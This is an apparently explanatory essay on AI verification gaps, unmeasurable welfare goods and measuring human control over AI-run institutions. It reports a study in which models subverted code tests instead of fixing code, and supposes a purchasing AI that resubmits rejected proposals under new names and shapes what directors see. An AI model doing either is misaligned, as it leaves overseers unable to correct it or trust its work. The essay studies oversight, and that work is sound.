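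Two other effects discourage checking. A firm that investigates failures produces tools and knowledge that help its rivals, who pay nothing for them. And if buyers can't tell whether work has been checked, they won't pay extra for checking, so careful firms lose business to careless ones.

### From skipped checks to a hollow economy

Unchecked agents may do something other than what people wanted. Let *τ*, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the agents follow people's intentions. If *s* is the share of the agents' work that people can check and *L* is the total amount of that work, then the model puts the loss at

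*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Suppose AI does 1,200 jobs and people can check 700 of them. If *τ* is 0.9, a tenth of the 500 unchecked jobs go wrong, so *X* is 50. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a harm to others that at first looks like a benefit. For example, a program may pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw, or an investment fund may report steady gains while its risk of collapse grows.

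Bad work uses up real resources, so the model subtracts *X* from what people can consume or invest. If *X* grows faster than productivity, people can have less to consume or invest even as output rises. The paper calls the end state a **Hollow Economy**, with very high measured output but little real value. The decline may be sudden, because hidden faults can surface together when something unusual happens.

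The model has a tipping point beyond which each extra agent does more harm than good. Suppose a checked job adds as much as a bad job wastes. If people check half of the work, extra agents never do net harm, even when *τ* is zero. If they check a fifth, extra agents do net harm when *τ* is below 0.75. If they check a tenth, that threshold rises to 0.89.

These thresholds depend on the harsh assumption that unchecked work adds nothing to output, even when it is good. In the example, 450 of the unchecked jobs went well but count for nothing. Real firms rely on plenty of work that nobody has inspected. If good unchecked jobs counted as much as checked ones, the threshold for an economy that checks a fifth of its work would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38. A Hollow Economy would still be possible, but only with much worse AI.

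The equations also leave out the most striking part of the argument, that national accounts count worthless work as income. The equations count only checked work as output, so they can describe a growing drain on output but not this error in the accounts. Catalini and colleagues make that part of the argument in prose and leave the full formal treatment of over-deployment to a later version.

### Who will do the checking in twenty years?

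A senior engineer can spot a dangerous design partly because she spent years writing ordinary code and seeing it fail. If AI takes over the ordinary code, her successors won't get that experience. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience settles at

*S* = (*T*_m + *T*_sim) / *d*

where *T*_m is the time people spend on routine work, *T*_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. Suppose that people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Experience settles at 5. If AI takes over four-fifths of the routine work, experience eventually falls to 1, and with pay unchanged each check costs five times as much. Firms save on junior salaries now and face a shortage of checkers later.

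A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly automates tasks instead of helping people do them. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent, though the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". These studies measure employment rather than skills. Their results are consistent with a future shortage of people who can check AI's work, but we won't know for years whether the young workers missing from these jobs would have become good at it. There is more direct evidence about training from robotic surgery, where Matthew Beane found in 2019 that trainee surgeons had to pick up essential skills unofficially because robots had reduced their part in operations.

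Experienced workers have a different problem, which the paper calls the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, her corrections become training data that helps the next system work without her. If she turned down the paid work, another lawyer would probably take it. Demand for her judgement on familiar contracts would then fall, but somebody would still have to check the unusual ones.

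Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience, as flight simulators do for pilots, and AI could make such training much cheaper. But Catalini and colleagues argue that a computer can also learn to do any task it can simulate perfectly, so simulation can bring people up to the edge of existing knowledge but no further.

### Why training favours tasks that are easy to check

In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a huge number of scores, so developers want them to be cheap and fast to produce. Programming and mathematics suit this method because developers can run a program against a set of tests, and a proof-checking program can confirm every step of a formal proof. Scoring career advice by its results would mean waiting to see how people's careers turn out,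 which is impractical for a million pieces of advice.

This complicates the model, which lets the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking it vary independently. If AI learns best on tasks that cost little to check, then many of the tasks it does well should be in the Safe Industrial Zone. Early use of AI fits this pattern. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular products generated conversation, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

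But a system that learned from checkable tasks can also do work that is harder to check. For example, it will answer fluently when asked for career advice. Even for checkable tasks, safety depends on how good the check is. The paper cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which advanced AI models learned during training to subvert the tests for their code instead of fixing the code.

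Developers have also tried to extend this kind of training to work that has no single right answer. One method uses a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. For a medical question, the rubric might give points for asking about other medicines and for explaining when to go to hospital. A second AI model reads the answer and awards the points. This is far cheaper than hiring a doctor to read everything, but the score is still a proxy for quality. An answer can earn every point and still frighten the patient into stopping her tablets. Developers can also drop the list and let the second model judge the answer as a whole. The score is then no longer limited to what the list includes, but it depends on that model's own judgement.

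### When AI checks AI

Firms can also use AI to check finished work. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this becomes cheaper as computing power grows, until it costs less than a human expert. They warn that such checks may create false confidence, because AI systems built in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI programmer makes a mistake in 10 percent of its jobs. If a checker misses one in ten of those mistakes, only 1 percent of the jobs go out with a mistake. If the checker shares most of the programmer's blind spots and misses eight in ten, 8 percent do. In both cases, the firm's records would show that it had checked every job.

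The model represents this with a penalty "much greater than 1". The size of the penalty matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't estimate it. Baker and colleagues' study gives some reason for hope. The cheating came to light because a second AI model was reading the first one's written reasoning, so AI checkers can catch faults that people would miss, at least when they work from different evidence than the system they are checking. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend using different families of models to do the work and to check it.

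### What studies of AI-assisted work show

Google's DORA reports, which study how organisations deliver software, found in 2024 and 2025 that greater use of AI was associated with less stable software delivery, even though people felt more productive. Catalini and colleagues read this as evidence that checking has fallen behind. They may be right, but firms that adopt AI quickly may be less careful in other ways, which could produce the same association. Stability is also a poor measure of value, since a small business might be better off with a booking system that occasionally fails than with none.

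Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) studied people who worked alongside AI. Output per worker rose by 50 percent and the quality of the text improved, but the work became much more alike. A reviewer who read one text at a time would have seen only the improvement. The similarity appears only when someone compares many texts, which few firms have a reason to do.

Neither finding shows whether customers or readers were better or worse off overall, so the two don't establish that a Hollow Economy has begun.

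### Could cheaper checks or the market close the gap?

Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given and do not estimate their model from data. The widening gap follows largely from their assumption that computing power can grow without limit and human experience can't. In *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said he enjoyed the paper's ideas but asked whether it was "theory slop". He suspected that AI had written parts of it and thought the economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument, though he added that there was no real way to know. In the acknowledgements, Catalini and colleagues thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for "scalable execution" and say that the human authors supplied intent and verification.

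A calibrated model would need to estimate how fast checking is improving. Mathematical proofs and protein shapes, two examples from Catalini and colleagues, are already easier to check than to find. Better tools can also shorten the wait for feedback, or let one expert review a summary of what many agents did.

People don't have to inspect everything, either. A firm that examines 400 randomly chosen jobs out of a million can estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points, and the sample doesn't need to grow if the million becomes a billion. Sampling is therefore a strong reply to the claim that checking can't keep up with volume. It works much less well for rare disasters. Even if all 400 jobs are sound, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75 percent, or 7,500 bad jobs in a million, and one of them might bring down a power grid. Sampling also requires someone who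 can recognise a bad job, so the problem of the long wait applies here too.

Markets punish some bad work too. The paper cites Zillow, an American property company whose pricing software systematically overvalued houses in 2021, as an early warning of what unchecked automation can do. But Zillow had bought the houses, so it bore much of the loss itself and had every reason to stop. Its case is better evidence that firms learn from expensive mistakes than that they can push the cost onto others. (Another of the paper's warnings, the failure of the Texas power grid in 2021, concerns a market that put too low a price on resilience and didn't involve AI agents.)

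Firms can also compete by guaranteeing their work. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent after a certification process that included simulated attacks. Catalini expects this to become common. He told Murray that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit." An insurer has a direct interest in knowing how often an agent fails and can charge careless firms more.

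Insurance depends on someone making a claim. A customer who loses money because a voice agent booked the wrong flight will complain, but parents may never know that their child learned a little less from a cheerful AI tutor. Markets and courts therefore seem likely to deal with much of the Runaway Risk Zone but to miss losses that are slow, thinly spread or hard to trace.

### The remedies and who promotes them

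Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms pay for more of the damage they cause, through liability rules and compulsory insurance. They also want public money for simulated training and for shared records of AI failures, so that firms don't repeat each other's mistakes. And they want AI systems to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check them.

The paper also proposes cryptographic provenance as a remedy, with tamper-evident records of which AI system did a piece of work, what data it used and who approved it. It recommends sharing safety information on blockchains and making payments between agents in stablecoins, which are digital currencies with a steady value. It calls open blockchain networks "essential" to keeping those payments neutral.

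Catalini has professional ties to this technology. According to his official MIT Sloan biography, *Christian Catalini*, he founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab, co-founded the payments company Lightspark, and helped create Diem, a digital currency backed by Facebook. In a June 2026 column listed on the lab's site, he argued for an open stablecoin standard. The biography describes Lightspark and Diem as past roles, so this is evidence of a long commitment to the technology but not of a current financial stake. The case for liability rules and better training doesn't depend on the technology.

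The case for cryptographic records is narrower than the paper suggests. Such a record can prove that a particular AI system wrote a diagnosis, that a named doctor approved it and that nobody altered it afterwards. This would help a court decide who should pay for a mistake. But the record can't show whether the diagnosis was right, and finding an error takes a doctor with the time and experience to look.

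## Which parts of human welfare resist measurement, and why?

A second doctor can often tell whether a diagnosis was right. It is harder to tell whether a town's old people live with dignity, or whether its children got a worthwhile education. Writers often say that such goods "resist measurement", which can mean that measuring them is impossible, that it costs too much, or that the measure is lossy. A lossy measure leaves out some information, as a compressed recording keeps the tune but loses some of the sound.

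A good can go unmeasured for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

| Why the good goes unmeasured | Example | Best measure available | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has paid to measure it | Unpaid care | Time-use diaries | Money for surveys |
| Its meaning depends on context | The worth of an education | Grades, graduation rates and job placement | Leaving some decisions to people who know the context |
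| It shares no scale with other goods | Dignity | Surveys of deprivation and mistreatment | Separate figures with no grand total |
| Rewarding it changes it | Friendship | Anonymous questions about whom people can count on | Measuring it without rewarding it |
| People's standards adapt | Autonomy | Questions about who makes which decisions | Asking about facts as well as feelings |

### Unpaid care and the cost of counting

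A woman who washes, feeds and sits with her elderly father does work that an agency would charge for. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of a country's output, includes the agency's work but not hers.

Statisticians can put a money value on unpaid care. In a time-use survey, a sample of people write down what they did during a whole day, and statisticians multiply the hours of care by a wage. Suppose a daughter spends 20 hours a week looking after her father. At a care worker's wage of $15 an hour, replacing her would cost $300 a week. If she gave up work that paid $40 an hour to look after him, the care costs her $800 a week. The two figures measure different things, and a government could reasonably publish both. Neither shows whether her father would let a stranger wash him, or how tired she is. The surveys also miss much of the time she spends on call, because if she cooks dinner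 while listening for a fall, she may write down only the cooking.

These gaps matter, but the biggest obstacle to better figures on care is expense. Amartya Sen (1985) describes in *The Standard of Living* how an earlier economist, A. C. Pigou, ran into the same problem. Pigou proposed a national minimum of housing, medical care, education, food, leisure and safety at work. He wanted to know which minimum would do most for people's welfare, but dropped the question because he couldn't get the mass of detailed information it needed.

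Poorer countries still struggle to measure health beyond death rates. *Distribution of self-reported health in India* notes that Indian health research has relied mainly on infant and maternal deaths, because fuller measures need complex datasets that such countries can't feasibly build. Narrow government programmes have changed those death rates without greatly changing the population's wider health.

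Decisions tend to rest on the information that is easiest to collect. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of a cost-benefit analysis for a new overpass. Planners can easily support the claim that it will speed up traffic and attract businesses to the city centre. If they have no data on other effects, such as the separation of neighbours, the analysis in effect values those losses at zero. The obstacle to measurement in this case is that nobody has paid for a survey.

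### What a grade leaves out

More money would do less to improve the figures on education. A teacher who writes a page about each student can tell a future nurse how her essay bears on patient care and a future journalist that his argument is hard to follow. But nobody can average those pages, and a university comparing ten thousand applicants wants a single number for each. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) cites the historians Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that American schools standardised their grades to suit administrators and employers.

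Nguyen takes his general explanation from the historian Theodore Porter. Detailed descriptions are sensitive to context, but readers need to know a good deal about that context to understand them. Numbers are easier to understand elsewhere because someone has removed the details that make sense only locally. The old English hide, like the Irish "farm of one cow", meant enough land to support a family. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same living, whereas ten acres each might give one man a good farm and another a bog.

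The best available figures for education combine grades, graduation rates and job placement. They show whether students learned what the examiners tested, finished their studies and found work. A 2026 University of Utah article on Nguyen's book *The Score* points out that software designed to raise graduation rates doesn't capture growth in students' curiosity, reflectiveness or creativity. A curiosity test might be worth adding, but a nurse and a journalist need different kinds of curiosity, and a test that changed with each student's aims couldn't be used to compare students.

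Even an accurate figure can lose the context that gives it meaning. A device can count screen time correctly, for example, without showing how the time was spent. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about Nguyen's book, recounts that his screen time once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad. His nine-year-old might spend hours watching silly videos or designing elaborate buildings in a computer game.

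The education writer Stephen Downes objects that this trade-off applies only to data combined across many people and settings. Data about one person in one setting can keep its nuance. He is right, and the Chinese gazetteers described earlier are official records that kept it. Making records comparable removes nuance, and large institutions often can't avoid doing so. Language models that read thousands of written comments may reduce this loss, but ordinary statistics will lose nuance however much anyone spends on them.

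Nguyen accepts that the loss is sometimes worth it. Cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates needs a precise target that everyone understands in the same way. He sees much less to gain from a shared standard for fitness, music or family life. He therefore recommends "value federalism", in which people set some standards nationally or globally, some within a community and some for themselves.

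### Dignity and the missing common scale

Sen finds a practical account of dignity in Adam Smith, who thought people needed to be able to appear in public without shame. What this takes depends on local custom, so a man may need leather shoes in one country but not in another. European household surveys now ask whether people can afford two pairs of shoes that fit and can replace worn-out clothes. The answers help identify people who stay indoors because they are poor, but they don't record humiliations unrelated to clothing, such as when an official makes a man explain his bowel disease in front of a queue.

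Researchers could ask about that in a survey too, so they could measure dignity at least roughly. It is harder for an office manager to decide whether sparing the man this embarrassment is worth two more minutes per case, because the survey results don't show how much time a gain in dignity is worth.

Commensuration means imposing one common scale on different qualities by turning them into amounts. In *Justice in the Vernacular*, Goodale (2023) follows the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry in arguing that human rights indicators depend on an elaborate and largely hidden process of commensuration.

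The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) is a case in which anyone can work out the hidden exchange rate. Since 2010 it has combined scores for health (*H*), education (*E*) and income (*I*) as

HDI = (*H* × *E* × *I*)^(1/3)

where

*H* = (life expectancy − 20) / 65

*I* = ln(average income / 100) / ln(750)

If a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an average income of $2,000 loses a year of life expectancy, a rise of about $160 in average income offsets the loss in the United Nations' Human Development Index. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an average income of $40,000, it takes a rise of about $4,300. In the index, a year of life in the richer country is therefore worth more than 25 times as much money. Probably nobody at the United Nations believes this, but it follows from a formula they chose for other reasons.

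Some philosophers doubt that a correct formula exists, though a better one might give more sensible exchange rates. *Incommensurable Values*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better for her. If they were equal, raising the lawyer's pay slightly, say by $1,000 a year, would make the legal career better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equal either.

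One reply is that one career may be better and she just doesn't know which. John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and counting a man's hairs more carefully doesn't settle whether he is bald. *A comparabilidade do íntrinseco e do superior* (2025), a commentary that argues from microeconomics, attributes the appearance of incommensurability to bias and framing.

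Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and it seems wrong to call them equally creative. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone untalented, each slightly less creative than the one before. We can compare the last one with Mozart. Chang thinks one small step along the line could not make comparison impossible, so we can compare Michelangelo with Mozart too.

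If Broome or Chang is right, a statistician can rule out absurd exchange rates between dignity and waiting time, but the facts do not determine a single correct one. This is the strongest argument that some measurement is impossible, but it applies only to a precise combined total, since a statistician can still measure each good separately.

We can sometimes use separate figures to compare two options without deciding how much of one good is worth how much of another. Sen calls this dominance reasoning. One way of life is better than another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. An office that starts treating people with more respect and works just as fast has improved, but if it works more slowly, we can't tell from the figures alone whether it has improved overall.

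A government that sees all its indicators of welfare rise may conclude that life has improved, however the goods they measure are weighted against each other. That conclusion doesn't follow if the indicators leave out even one important good.

### Friendship and the effect of rewards

Some goods may depend on people refusing to put a price on them. Suppose someone offers a husband a large sum to leave his wife for a month. Raz thinks the husband's indignation is part of having that kind of relationship. He claims that a person who regards companionship and money as exchangeable can't have this kind of companionship, though he may have a good life of another sort. Raz does not claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person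 has joined.

Raz's argument is about treating friendship as something to trade, and counting friends in an anonymous survey doesn't do that. Researchers often ask people whether they have relatives or friends they can count on in trouble. The answers are useful because they identify people who have nobody. They don't distinguish a friend who would lend money from one who knows when to stay quiet, but asking the question harms neither friendship.

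In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and the numbers stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A plausible explanation is that parents had tried to be on time out of consideration for the staff, and came to see lateness as something they could buy. This differs from Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking a good, because the measure of lateness remained accurate while the parents' consideration seems to have changed.

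Work done for its own sake can suffer in the same way. Nguyen became a philosopher because he liked large, strange questions. As 99% Invisible tells it, his colleagues talked constantly about which journals ranked highest, and he began to assume that success meant climbing the list. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession.

Yet scoring an activity doesn't always spoil it. Nguyen gets bored within a minute if he only stands by a river, but when he is fly-fishing for trout he can concentrate for hours, and he starts to notice the insects, the hummingbirds and the wild asparagus. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes his summary, "Catching fish is the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing". An angler who catches nothing may still have had a splendid day. The goal helps him because he can drop it whenever it stops serving the purpose.

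### Value capture

Nguyen calls the loss of that freedom value capture. A person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number. Value capture happens when they adopt that version unaltered and it comes to dominate their decisions.

One of Nguyen's relatives took a long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goal. He guesses that the friends never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

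Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the rankings of American law schools in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, and applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants deferred to the rankings. A school that put its effort into serving a poor local community dropped in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their original missions. In Nguyen's account, the administrators may have kept their values and yielded to pressure, but most students seemed to care about the rank itself.

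If someone counts her steps for three months, asks whether she feels healthier, and stops if she doesn't, she has not undergone value capture. A person can be captured without changing what she says she believes. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge every article she writes by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture. A survey of the academic's values would not detect it, because her answers would stay the same.

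Nguyen suggests that people let this happen partly because numbers are easy to take in, and psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe what they can easily take in. A score also relieves people of hard choices and makes their lives easy to explain to strangers. People may even pursue a score for its own sake. The committee behind the HDI published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to Merry, governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, though it carried no concrete reward.

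People often choose to let a metric guide them, as when they buy a Fitbit because they want it to push them. Nguyen accepts that the choice may be free and the trade sometimes worthwhile, but he objects that the values don't fit the person adopting them. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people find out how to live by trying a goal and noticing whether it leaves them absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of tackling ever harder climbs and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them gracefully, and came home happy. Someone who takes a goal exactly as an institution supplies it skips this adjustment. Nguyen compares their consent to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where the only choice is to accept or refuse all the terms.

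His paper gives better evidence that value capture happens than that it makes lives worse. He relies on argument and his own experience to support the claim that it does. Some captured people may be better off, such as someone who drank too much until he started spending his evenings running because of an app.

If Nguyen is right about the harm, though, a satisfaction survey is a poor way to find it. Suppose a student applies to law school because she wants to help immigrants. Over a year of reading rankings, she comes to want the highest-ranked school that will take her, and she gets in. She sincerely rates her satisfaction nine out of ten. Her rating correctly reflects how well her life meets her present wishes, but she has lost the wish to help immigrants, which the survey doesn't measure.

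A survey could detect some cases of value capture. Nguyen was bored, and would presumably have said so if asked. But he notes that a captured person may also be wholehearted and full of energy, as a businessman who cares only about money often is. To find such people, a researcher would have to ask them on two dates what they want and compare the answers.

Even then, a changed answer may be a sign of growth. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was good in jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if his taste still matched hers exactly ten years later. The telling sign of capture is a new wish that matches the metric exactly.

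### Autonomy and standards that adapt

Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his lot. We would not say he is doing well just because he is satisfied. Sen argues that people with little hope often stop wanting what they can't have, to protect themselves from disappointment. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to circumstances in this way adaptive preferences.

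A simple formula shows what this does to a survey. Let *h* be how good someone's conditions are, *e* the standard she has come to expect, and *r* the score she reports, so that

*r* = *h* − *e*

Suppose people rate their welfare by subtracting their expectations from their conditions. If a woman's conditions fall from 6 to 4 and her expectations fall from 2 to 0, she reports 4 both times, and the survey misses the decline in her conditions. But if two neighbours both have expectations of 2 and their conditions are 6 and 4, they report 4 and 2, which ranks them correctly. Self-reports can therefore be a good way to compare people with similar standards, but a bad way to compare groups whose standards differ or to track welfare while standards change.

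Research on health in India is consistent with this. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* states that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates are typically higher among the poor. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's own reports with medical tests on the same individuals and found that the reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease.

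These findings don't prove that the poor have lowered their standards. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and people who can afford a doctor are more likely to hear that they have it. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) looked more directly at how people judge their own health. It divided the sample by sex, education and rural or urban residence, and found that women in different regions perceived their health differently. All of this evidence compares groups. It makes it plausible that a population could get used to a decline without reporting it, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

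Autonomy, meaning real control over one's own life, seems especially hard to measure by asking people how satisfied they are, since a woman who has never expected to decide anything may not feel the lack. The best measures therefore ask about facts. Household surveys in many poorer countries ask married women who decides about their health care, large purchases and visits to relatives. These questions identify a wife who needs permission to see a doctor, even if she is content. They miss the wife who officially decides but always chooses whatever avoids an argument, and any decision the survey's designers didn't think of.

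They also require somebody to say that a contented woman lacks something important. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, criticises Sen for this. If researchers may set aside what people say they want, they can substitute their own preferences. Measurement can't settle that dispute, but it can help to narrow it, because a researcher can report both the woman's contentment and her need for permission without overruling her.

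Sen concluded only that the issue with comparing people by the strength of their desires was "not impossibility, but distortion." Distortion is worse than loss in one respect. A graduation rate doesn't measure curiosity, but a satisfaction score that stays high while conditions get worse is evidence for the wrong conclusion.

### The case for measuring anyway

People who measure welfare can accept most of this and still say that their figures are useful. The scores out of ten that people give their own lives can predict what they do later, even though no instrument can check whether one person's seven matches another's. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that those who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and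 to visit a hospital. A single score predicted these outcomes better than a whole set of economic and social facts about the person.

Something similar is true of health. A 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, cited in *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India*, found that in the great majority of studies, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. A person may notice symptoms that no doctor has diagnosed yet. *‘In general, how do you feel today?’* adds that people's views of their own health largely shape what they do about it, including whether they seek treatment, so those views matter even when they are mistaken.

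The formula for adaptation shows how both sides can be right. Scores that predict behaviour among people with similar standards may still fail to show a slow decline that lowers everyone's standards together. Their predictive power is therefore good evidence that they contain real information, but it does little to show that nothing has changed when they stay flat for thirty years.

Satisfaction scores can also catch losses that income figures miss, so people who worry that indicators improve while life gets worse have a reason to collect them. Sen gives the example of a person who would prefer this year's goods to last year's in either year. By the usual definition, her real income has risen. But suppose she now gets less out of everything, perhaps because she is lonelier. Last year she would have rated last year's goods 8 and this year's 10, but now she rates them 4 and 6. Her satisfaction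 has fallen from 8 to 6 even though her real income is up.

Sen proposes judging welfare by what people can do and be, which he calls their capabilities, rather than by income or satisfaction. A man with a parasite may eat more than his poorer neighbour and still be worse nourished. Detecting this requires measuring nourishment rather than food or income.

A larger example comes from Britain, where the death rate fell steadily from 1780 to 1820 though the working class got little richer. From 1820 to 1840 their wealth seems to have grown slightly, but the death rate began to rise. Someone who tracked only income would have misjudged both periods. The HDI makes odd trade-offs between its components, but it would at least have included life expectancy.

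Capability measures require somebody to choose which capabilities count. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that if the choice rests on what people desire, adaptation becomes a problem again. Most indices also record what people have achieved, which is easier to observe than what they could have done. In practice, the rival approaches may differ less than their supporters suggest. David Clark, in *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, used a survey of how ordinary South Africans understand a good life and found that capabilities overlapped with both happiness and resources. A careful government could publish measures of all three and look most closely at where they diverge.

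The best practical argument for measuring unpaid care is that budgets otherwise leave it out. Suppose a hospital saves money by sending elderly patients home two days early. One patient's daughter now gets up three times a night to turn her father in bed, and her work appears in nobody's accounts. Putting a price on her hours would leave out her exhaustion and her reasons for looking after him. But if the hospital had to subtract that price from its savings, its managers might find that the early discharge saved nothing.

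## Can human control over AI-run institutions be measured?

People control an institution only if it would act differently when they want something different. This is a counterfactual fact, so a record of what actually happened can't establish it. Even if the hospital counted the daughter's hours, its accounts wouldn't show whether she could have stopped it from sending her father home early, because that depends on what the hospital would have done if she had objected.

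### A board that always says yes

Suppose an AI system does the purchasing for a chain of hospitals. It compares suppliers and sends a shortlist of proposals to the board of directors for a vote. In one year the board approves all 200. This could happen whether the directors have complete control or none. They may read every page, and the system may have learned from years of refusals to send only what they will accept. Or they may sign without reading, and if they ever rejected a purchase, the system would resubmit it under another name until they approved it.

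We want to know what share of the board's objections change what the hospitals buy. The board made no objections, so that share is undefined. Its 100 percent approval rate fits both explanations equally well.

Medical researchers face a similar problem, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. They give the drug to some patients at random and compare the groups. An auditor could likewise have the board refuse 20 proposals chosen at random and follow what happens to those purchases. This would test for control that is hard to find in records, though the hospitals may lose a good supplier. The test also covers only the kind of decision the auditor tries, so it could show that the board can refuse a brand of surgical gloves but not that it can switch off the purchasing system.

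### What the votes leave out

The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that researchers who study power by watching who wins open disputes miss much of it. He agreed with earlier critics that powerful people can keep an issue from reaching a vote. One of his examples, from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, compares two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with dirty air. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Gary's council votes from the early 1950s would show no defeat for clean air. Crenson concluded that the company hardly needed to lobby, because its reputation for power was enough to keep people from raising the subject.

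In the purchasing example, the AI system decides what reaches the shortlist. If it drops every small local supplier, the directors can study each proposal, vote freely and have all their refusals respected, yet never buy from one of those suppliers, because they can't approve an option they have never heard of.

Lukes added that power may work best when it shapes what people want, so that they have nothing to object to. Suppose the system has also written the directors' briefings for ten years, and the directors have come to believe that good purchasing means only low prices, so they approve sincerely. Random refusals would not reveal this influence, just as satisfaction surveys can miss adaptive preferences and value capture.

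This part of Lukes's argument is the hardest to test. A researcher who claims that the directors would otherwise have wanted something else may only be describing what the researcher wants. A comparison can help a little. Crenson compared Gary with neighboring East Chicago, and an auditor could look for a similar hospital chain where people still write the briefings. If its directors care about local jobs and reliable deliveries, that is some evidence of influence, though the two boards will also differ in other ways.

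### Checking the people who approve

The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests several warning signs in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND. He would look at how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. He stresses trends because each decision to delegate may make sense on its own, but thousands of them together may leave no human really deciding anything.

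Overrides are easy to count and hard to interpret. If the system makes a bad proposal with probability *e*, and the directors catch a bad proposal with probability *d*, they will override it at the rate

*o* = *e* × *d*

Suppose the system at first made mistakes in 12.5 percent of its proposals and the directors caught 80 percent of them, so they overrode 10 percent of proposals. Overrides then fall to 2 percent. If the directors still catch 80 percent of mistakes, the system's error rate has fallen to 2.5 percent. But the override rate would also be 2 percent if the system were as unreliable as before and the directors now caught only 16 percent of its mistakes.

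*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes sending overseers examples that they ought to flag and checking whether they do. An auditor could use this method to test an institution's directors. If the directors stop 16 of 20 planted bad proposals, they are probably still paying attention, but if they stop only 3, they are probably signing whatever arrives. This works only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

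A commenter on the post thought the test would catch many failures, but mainly those its designers expect and can easily stage. It would also miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. For example, a reviewer may recognise a problem but keep quiet because a written warning would make the organisation legally liable, or she may report it promptly to managers who take six months to respond.

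*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up an earlier proposal that an overseer is effective only if she can change the outcome, has access to the information she needs, has enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and wants to do the job properly. Each of these requirements needs a different remedy when it isn't met. For example, extra time won't help a reviewer who would lose her job for saying no. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which uses the phrase "fictional human oversight", therefore recommends checking reviewers' expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation, and whether they were able to change outcomes in practice.

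The timing of approval also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an AI agent asks for approval after it has already wired the money.

Some remedies take little effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's, and that they give written reasons whether they agree or disagree. Boudreaux similarly writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

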